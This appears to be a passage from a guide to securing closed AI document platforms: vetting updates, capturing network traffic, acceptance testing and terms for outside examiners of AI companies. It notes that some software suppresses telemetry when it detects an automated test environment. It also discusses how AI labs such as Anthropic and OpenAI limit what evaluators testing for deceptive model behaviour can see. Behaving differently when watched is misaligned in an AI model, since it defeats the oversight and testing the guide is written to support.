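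2. **Scan it.** Malware scanners look for known harmful code. Staff also list the components that are new since the last version and read the release notes for words such as "usage" and "analytics".
3. **Carry it in.** Staff use a drive reserved for this purpose, or a one-way link, which is hardware that can transmit in only one direction. Inside, they compute the hash again and compare it with the recorded one.
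4. **Install it on a test copy.** This is a second installation with the same settings as the real platform and invented documents.
5. **Compare the settings before and after.** Every difference needs an explanation, including settings that have disappeared.
6. **Capture network traffic during start-up and use.** Staff record every connection the test copy attempts while they log in, search documents and ask the model questions.
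7. **Approve it.** A second person looks at the differences and the capture, then approves that exact hash.
8. **Install it.** The engineer installs the approved package with the firewall closed, and keeps the old version in case he has to go back.
9. **Repeat the comparison and the capture on the real platform.** It has real licences and years of accumulated settings, so it may behave differently from the copy.

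Release notes vary in how prominently they mention features that connect to the internet. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.22.0 of NeMo Guardrails list usage reporting as a key feature and explain how to opt out. When Hugging Face added an update check to its command-line tool in version 1.0, the release notes mentioned it in one line of a long list of technical changes.

A platform that holds secrets needs a one-way link that brings updates in and lets nothing out. Rockwell Automation's *Secure connectivity principles for operational technology* recommends that factories do the opposite and allow only outbound traffic, because their main risk is that somebody outside will send commands to their machines. Since the receiving side cannot report a damaged file over an inbound-only link, a person has to notice the failed hash and ask for the file again.

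#### Comparing settings

In an invented comparison, the regulator's gateway has 400 settings before the update and 403 afterwards. Seven have changed value, four are new and one has been removed. Six of the changed values are version numbers. The seventh is the address of the log store, which the installer has reset to "local", so entries would have stayed on the gateway. One of the new settings is "usage reports: on". The removed setting had turned off automatic licence renewal, so the gateway returns to its default of contacting the supplier. A person who looked only for changed values would have missed both the usage reports and the licence renewal.

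Staff should compare the settings the program is actually using before and after an update, because in both GitHub's tool and GitLab, an environment variable overrides the setting stored in the file. GitLab can report which of the two is in force. A mistake that predates the update, such as the word "enabled" in Hugging Face's offline setting, will be the same before and after, so staff can find it only by checking network traffic.

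#### Capturing traffic

Unstructured's *chore*, a note on a June 2025 change to software that extracts text from documents, describes a test that used a network capture to record all the connections made during a job. The team ran the same job under five conditions, on files including web pages, scanned images and slides.

| Condition | Traffic with outside addresses |
|---|---|
| Default settings, models already stored | About 24 kilobytes, two addresses |
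| Default settings, models missing | About 395 megabytes, four addresses |
| Model lookups off, usage reports on | About 8 kilobytes, one address |
| Both off | None |
| Both off, models missing | None; the job stopped with an error |

When the models were missing and the settings were left at their defaults, the program downloaded the models and finished the job as usual. This would be a bad surprise on a platform that was supposed to be closed, for example if an update had emptied the folder where the models were stored. With both settings in place, the program produced an error instead, which is what an operator should want.

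The two extra addresses in the second row appeared because Hugging Face's site redirected the program to the servers that hold the files. If a firewall had refused the first request, the capture would not have revealed them. The regulator should therefore capture traffic twice. In the first run, as Wang also suggests, the test copy has internet access and no real data. In the second, the firewall blocks connections as it will in use, and staff check that the platform still works.

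Staff should start the test copy by hand, in the same way as the real one, because some software sends no telemetry when it detects an automated testing system. NeMo Guardrails does this so that NVIDIA's statistics include only real users. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the same exception for a library that trains models. An operator who runs the capture inside an automated testing system will see no telemetry, approve the update and then find telemetry leaving the real platform.

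A capture also has to run long enough to record infrequent connections. Unstructured's longest recorded connection lasted 75 seconds, which is enough for a model download but far too short for periodic traffic. GitLab's *Usage statistics* says that Service Ping, the report Wikimedia's administrators nearly missed, is sent weekly.

| Connection | When it occurs | Capture needed |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's connection test | At start-up | One restart |
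| NeMo Guardrails' usage report | Every 10 minutes | Half an hour |
| Delinea's update check | Once a day | A full day |
| GitLab's Service Ping | Once a week | A full week |
| Certificate renewal, in Wang's example | After three months | Permanent monitoring |

A week on the test copy seems reasonable for routine updates, since holding every update for three months would be far too long. Problems that don't appear during that week have to be found in the firewall's log of refused connections.

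Staff should capture traffic on the network, not on the machine being tested, and should include a workstation because requests can come from the browser, as they can with h2oGPT. Most of the traffic will be encrypted, so staff will see its destination and volume but not its content. That is usually enough, since on a closed platform any outside destination needs an explanation.

The procedure takes perhaps two days of an engineer's time per update, spread over a week or more. The two-person clinic may also lack a second set of graphics processors for a test copy. It can test on an ordinary computer with a very small model, because most unwanted connections come from the surrounding software. Some depend on the model, so the final traffic capture on the real platform matters more when the test copy uses a different one. If this is still too much work, the clinic should at least have someone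 else manage the firewall and review the connections it blocked the day after each update.

### How small risks add up

Suppose that each update has a 2% chance of resetting a network setting. The figure is invented, since nobody seems to have published a real rate. If p is the chance per update and n the number of updates, the chance of at least one reset is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each update has a 2% chance of causing a reset, a component updated monthly has about a 22% chance of at least one reset a year (1 − 0.98^12). A platform with 15 such components has 180 updates a year, which raises the chance to about 97%, with an average of three or four resets. An operator of a platform that size should plan for resets as routine events.

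The formula assumes that the updates are independent, meaning that a reset in one doesn't change the chance of a reset in another. This is often false. If all 15 components keep their settings in one shared file and update on the same night, there are only 12 chances a year for a reset. The chance of at least one reset in a year is then 22%, but each reset affects all 15 components.

The same arithmetic can be used to compare countermeasures. In the table, which also uses invented figures, the test copy catches nine resets in ten and the outside firewall has a mistaken opening 1% of the time.

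| Countermeasures | Chance of an open route per update | Over 12 updates | Over 180 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 22% | 97% |
| Test copy | 0.2% | 2.4% | 30% |
| Outside firewall | 0.02% | 0.24% | 3.5% |
| Both | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.4% |

On these numbers, the firewall helps more than the test copy and takes less work. But this also assumes that the firewall and the settings fail independently. If engineers open the firewall to install updates, it is open just when the settings are most likely to reset, and most of its benefit is lost. If they must open it, the rule should allow only one destination and expire automatically after an hour.

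### The danger of updating too late

An operator could reduce these risks by updating less often, but known flaws would then stay unpatched for longer. On the quarterly schedule that Wang describes for air-gapped systems, a fix released at a random time is installed about six and a half weeks later on average, and up to three months later. With monthly updates, the average delay is about two weeks.

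Isolation makes many flaws harder to exploit because an attacker on the internet cannot reach the platform. It does not protect against a malicious employee or a harmful file that arrives among legitimate ones. The sixty reports about the infusion pump came from hospitals. If one hospital's computers were infected, the program that opens the reports would be the first part of the platform exposed.

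The urgency of a fix therefore depends on where the component sits. In *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, Ginter highlights the advice that industrial sites should most thoroughly patch the equipment most exposed to the internet. Ginter's employer sells one-way links, but following this advice does not require buying one. For the regulator, the most exposed parts are the machine that downloads updates, the scanning station and the software that reads incoming documents.

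In September 2026, for example, Hugging Face's *huggingface-hub 1.31.0* fixed a flaw in one download function that could let a file name supplied by a server cause a file to be saved outside the intended folder on Windows. The flaw poses little risk to a model server that never downloads anything. It could affect the regulator's download machine, which handles every package before it enters the platform, if that machine runs Windows. Staff should update the library there within days, but the copy on the model server can probably wait for the next routine update.

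Suppliers often put security fixes and new features in the same version, so an operator who needs the fix may have to accept new telemetry with it. If the outside firewall is dependable, the regulator can cut the week of traffic capture to an hour for an urgent fix, because the firewall will still block any connection that the short test misses. Without it, the regulator has to either leave a known flaw unpatched during the full test or risk installing an update that makes an undetected connection.

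### Malicious updates and infected media

An update can also contain malicious code. A valid signature proves that the package came from the supplier and hasn't been changed since. If an attacker has already broken into the supplier's systems, the harmful version also has a valid signature and passes every check in step 1. Scanners may miss it because the code is new.

Waiting helps because other customers may discover the problem first. The regulator could wait two weeks before installing routine updates, except for fixes to flaws that attackers are already using. Its download machine would still get its fixes within days. Two weeks is a compromise, because a careful attacker can stay hidden for longer.

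The traffic capture may reveal a malicious update that contacts its author, unless the code delays that contact. The outside firewall keeps the update from sending documents out directly, but it could still corrupt files, falsify answers or hide data in something a user later exports. If the regulator keeps the previous version and a clean backup, it can recover from the damage it detects.

Drives that staff carry in and out can bring in malware from the download machine and take out documents copied onto them by malware or by an engineer's mistake. The simplest rule is that once a drive has been inside, it never leaves except to be destroyed. Write-once discs make this inexpensive for routine updates. The three software packages in GitLab's instructions total about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a 25-gigabyte disc. The model's 48 gigabytes of weights do not fit, but GitLab points out that they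 don't need replacing when the software changes.

The station that scans the drives should have no connection to the platform, and its malware definitions need updating more often than anything else the regulator runs. A one-way link removes the need for drives, but it will also deliver infected packages, so packages have to be scanned before they are sent over it.

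## Testing the restrictions together

A closed firewall makes many wrong settings harmless, and if the firewall is open, correct settings still let little out. Documents leave the platform when the firewall and the settings fail at the same time, and investigators then need the log to find out which ones. An operator that tests one restriction at a time can miss these combined failures.

### An incident in four steps

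Suppose the medicines regulator has not yet adopted most of the countermeasures described so far. Its platform engineer also manages the firewall, and its analysts' ordinary computers share a clipboard with the platform.

- March 3, 18:10: The installer for a new gateway version fails because it cannot download a component. The platform engineer opens the firewall to all outgoing traffic for an hour, then forgets to close it.
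- March 3, 18:40: The update resets the document search to its default, a cloud service that converts text into embeddings. That night the gateway rebuilds its search index and sends the sixty pump reports to the service.
- March 13: The new version writes much longer log entries, and the disk is almost full. The storage administrator cuts the retention period from seven years to 30 days.
- March 18: An analyst with a press statement due pastes a paragraph of the pump summary, including the factory's name, into her personal chatbot account to shorten it.

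On April 20 a journalist phones and asks about the factory by name. Nobody at the regulator meant harm, and each control seems to have worked. The gateway permitted every request, the output check never received a file, and the remaining log entries pass the hash check. One update both reset the search and filled the disk, so the failures were not independent.

The name could have leaked through the search service, the paste, or somebody at a hospital. The log now goes back only to March 21, so it no longer shows who read the summary. The external anchors prove that older entries existed, but not what they contained. Investigators need records that the platform's administrators could not change or delete.

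| Step | Record that would reveal it | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer opens the firewall | The firewall's change history, copied to another department | Who opened it and for how long |
| The update resets the search | Settings saved before and after the update | Whether the update or a person changed the setting |
| The reports go to the cloud service | The firewall's traffic record | Whether documents left, and roughly how much text |
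| The administrator shortens the log | A second copy of the log and its retention settings | Who read the summary, and when the older entries disappeared |
| The analyst pastes the paragraph | The DLP record on her ordinary computer | Whether the name left this way |

The traffic record is useful even though the traffic is encrypted, because it shows how much data was sent. Sixty reports totalling 50,000 words take up about 300 kilobytes as text. If only 20 kilobytes went to the search service, most of the reports cannot have left that way, even compressed. Without this record, the regulator would probably have to treat every patient in all sixty reports as affected.

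### An acceptance test with the owner's permission

A supplier's own tests would not have found this incident, because it depended on how the regulator's staff ran the software. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, makes a similar argument about AI companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, a risk may depend on whether a company's monitors cover every place where it uses the model.

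The regulator should therefore test the installed platform before it admits real documents. The tester needs written permission from the platform's owner (the person accountable for it) and from the supplier or cloud host if either runs the machines. The permission should list the tester, the dates, the systems and someone who can stop the test at any hour. Administrators should not know the exact day, but the owner must, because someone may otherwise mistake the test for a real incident and shut down the platform.

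| Test | Expected response | Time allowed | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a dummy workflow from an administrator's account without the second approval | The system refuses, and someone outside the platform team receives an alert | Refusal at once, alert within 15 minutes | The refusal, the alert and the setting's history |
| Change one entry in a copy of the log and recompute the later hashes | The comparison with the external anchor fails and shows roughly where | One working day | Both copies, the anchor and the checking program's output |
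| Send an invented patient report, marked secret, to the output check | The reviewer refuses it and reports the attempt | One working day | The file, its hash and the reviewer's reasons |
| Look for outside connections after an update | The firewall refuses every connection not on its list, and staff explain each refusal | Refusal at once, explanation by the next working day | Both sets of settings, the traffic capture and the refused connections |

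The time limits are suggestions. If the system accepts the dummy workflow, the alert becomes the main protection, and someone should reverse the change within four hours. A small clinic might accept that result, but the regulator should not.

In the log test, the tester alters a copy of the log, never the real one. The tester should also hand over an unaltered copy, without revealing which is which. Otherwise, a checking program that always reports a fault would pass.

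The marking makes the invented report easy to catch. The tester should also submit a model's paraphrase of the same facts without the marking, which is closer to what an honest analyst might send. He should give his own address as the recipient so that neither version reaches anyone else if the reviewer approves it.

An empty list of refused connections can mean that no program tried to connect, or that the firewall has stopped logging. To tell these apart, the tester tries to connect to a server he controls and checks whether the attempt appears on the list.

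These tests examine the restrictions separately. To test them together, the tester can stage the March incident on the test copy with invented documents and keep a diary of what he does. Investigators then get two days to reconstruct the events from the records. If the diary contains 12 facts and the investigators recover nine, the other three show which records are missing or hard to use. The tester can make the exercise harder by withholding the gateway's log, as if an administrator had deleted it.

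After the platform opens, the regulator repeats the tests on a schedule. The hours below are rough estimates for all staff and exclude the update procedure.

| When | Test | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| After each monthly update | Outside connections | 24 |
| Every month | Marked or paraphrased document | 12 |
| Every quarter | Unapproved change and altered log copy | 24 |
| Every year | Reconstruction by three people over two days | 48 |

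This adds up to 108 hours, or 13 and a half working days. The owner should renew the permission every year and vary the dates. When an administrator leaves, the tester should also check that the person's old account no longer works.

### How much a clean record proves

Passing a test proves that a control responded correctly to one action, on one day, in one version of the software. A series of passes can support a wider claim if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n such trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

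p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above this limit, a clean series would happen less than one time in 20. The limit is about 10% after 30 clean trials and about 1% after 300. The shortcut overstates the limit when there are very few trials, but the exact limit is still 53% after a year of clean quarterly tests and 22% after 12 clean monthly tests.

One failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. The regulator should repair the fault and restart the count, because the earlier trials tested the control before the repair. A major update is also a reason to restart the count.

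Many trials that look separate are not independent. A program that refuses a dummy workflow once will refuse the identical request 299 more times, so repeating it adds almost nothing. The tester has to vary the account, the project, the type of change and the time of day. When people review the requests, reading 300 invented files at five minutes each takes 25 hours, and the reviewers may start to recognise them.

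Random tests understate how often a deliberate insider would succeed, because he chooses the case most likely to work. Suppose one tired reviewer handles 5% of files and misses one bad file in five, while the other reviewers miss none. A bad file sent at a random time gets through 1% of the time (0.05 × 0.20). An analyst who knows the rota can wait for the tired reviewer and succeed 20% of the time. He can also learn from each refusal, or stop when he suspects a test.

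The list of who holds which power is better evidence about the risk from insiders than a count of clean trials. The regulator can also search for weaknesses by giving a skilled tester the platform engineer's permissions on the test copy and a week to make a change that leaves no record. If the tester succeeds, the regulator has a definite fault to repair. A failed attempt doesn't rule out faults, because another tester or more time might reveal them.

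### Self-assessment, certification and outside examiners

The platform's own staff can test it most cheaply, and they know where it is fragile. But engineers tend to test for the mistakes they thought of when they built the system, and they have a reason to overlook embarrassing results. Someone from another department should therefore choose the tests and keep the evidence, even if an engineer has to operate the equipment. Two small organisations could also test each other's platforms.

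Certification checks an organisation against a fixed list of requirements. NIST's SP 800-171 sets requirements for organisations outside the US government that hold the government's sensitive but unclassified information. The US defence programme CMMC (Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification) checks whether contractors meet them. At CMMC's Level 2, which uses a version with 110 requirements, some contractors assess themselves and others need an accredited outside assessor. The result is valid for three years, and a senior company official must confirm each year that the company still complies.

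The 110 requirements include separation of duties, protection of logs and a firewall that refuses traffic by default, but they do not require an external anchor. The assessor can check many of them by reading documents and interviewing staff, without attempting a forbidden action. A contractor can also hold a conditional certificate for up to 180 days without meeting some of the lower-weighted requirements, which can include separation of duties. The full certificate lasts three years, during which a platform may receive 36 monthly updates. A buyer should treat the certificate as evidence of a reasonable foundation and still ask for recent test results. The medicines regulator, though not a defence contractor, can use SP 800-171 as a free checklist.

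An outside examiner can choose tests that fit the platform, but the operator still controls what the examiner sees. The contract has to specify who decides on access, what the examiner may publish and what the operator may remove.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let examiners see and publish

Two AI companies have recently published unusually detailed terms for outside examiners. The terms deal with the same conflict between secrecy and verification, but the examiners study the companies' models and safety practices, so their work is not evidence about governed AI platforms.

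On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people have company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides whether material belongs in one. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among the categories.

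METR's first major report under such access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on November 5 and estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, and Anthropic did not pay for it. The report says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions only because it had secured the right to do so.

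A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic about the redactions. On December 4, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the missing information because competitors could use it. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they cannot check the conclusion themselves.

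OpenAI gives its examiners less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the examiners. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study and states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can publish which requests OpenAI declined, and its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

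Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the examiners cannot read the company's internal messages, and if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that examiners can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

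EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) cites Nightingale researchers who think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. At the medicines regulator, a similar rule would let managers listen in, and a junior engineer who wanted to mention the firewall he had left open would probably say nothing.

Access also does not make an examiner independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR had itself disclosed the social ties, and it has since published at least one opinion inconvenient to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that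 the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This answers part of Gyges' criticism, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement, which it entered voluntarily.

There is no standard contract to copy. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report, or who should pay them. The regulator can still borrow the better terms. Its board, not the platform team, should hire the examiner, receive the complete report and decide disputes about access. The examiner should be free to publish which requests the regulator refused and whether redactions affected the conclusions. Any employee should be able to talk to the examiner privately.

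The regulator should also keep the examiner's first draft. METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of an earlier review of Anthropic, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what had changed.

An examiner with wide access can also leak secrets. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its keys for public AI models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an exposed address in May. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. The regulator can reduce this risk by having examiners work on the regulator's computers and take their notes out through the output check. Someone other than the platform team should then review the notes, since the notes may criticise that team.

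### An order of work

An organisation that cannot do everything at once should start with inexpensive measures that keep working when other controls fail. The rough estimates below are for a modest-sized platform whose operator already has the necessary equipment. A complicated network could double them.

| Order | Work | Reason for its place | Setup | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send a copy of the log and its latest hash to an outside party | Nobody can recreate lost evidence | 2 days | 1 hour a week |
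| 2 | Have someone outside the platform team run a firewall that refuses by default | It also blocks mistakes made in updates and settings | 3 days | 1 hour a week |
| 3 | Limit the size of exports and appoint a reviewer | One file can hold every record | 1 day | Depends on the number of requests |
| 4 | List administrative powers, end shared accounts and require second approvals | This takes negotiation as well as technical work | 4 days | 2 hours a month |
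| 5 | Block copying through the clipboard and ask users which workflows they need | Blocking alone encourages workarounds | 2 days | 2 hours a month |
| 6 | Compare the gateway's log with the model server's count | It needs a program and a reliable log | 4 days | 1 hour a week |
| 7 | Build a test copy and capture traffic for each update | It takes the most time, and the firewall already limits the harm | 5 days | 2 days an update |

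The whole list takes about 21 working days to set up. The first three items take six, so the two-person clinic could finish them in a week if its partner hospital agreed to hold the log copy and manage the firewall. The clinic should run each item's acceptance test as soon as that item is in place, because an untested log copy may turn out to be unreadable when it is needed.

Local circumstances can change the order. On an air-gapped platform, the second item only requires confirming that no cable or wireless link exists, which may take half a day. If researchers already export hundreds of files a week, the size limit should come first, since an administrator can set it in an afternoon. An outside examiner is most useful after the first four items are done, because one hired earlier would spend several expensive days finding gaps the staff already know about.
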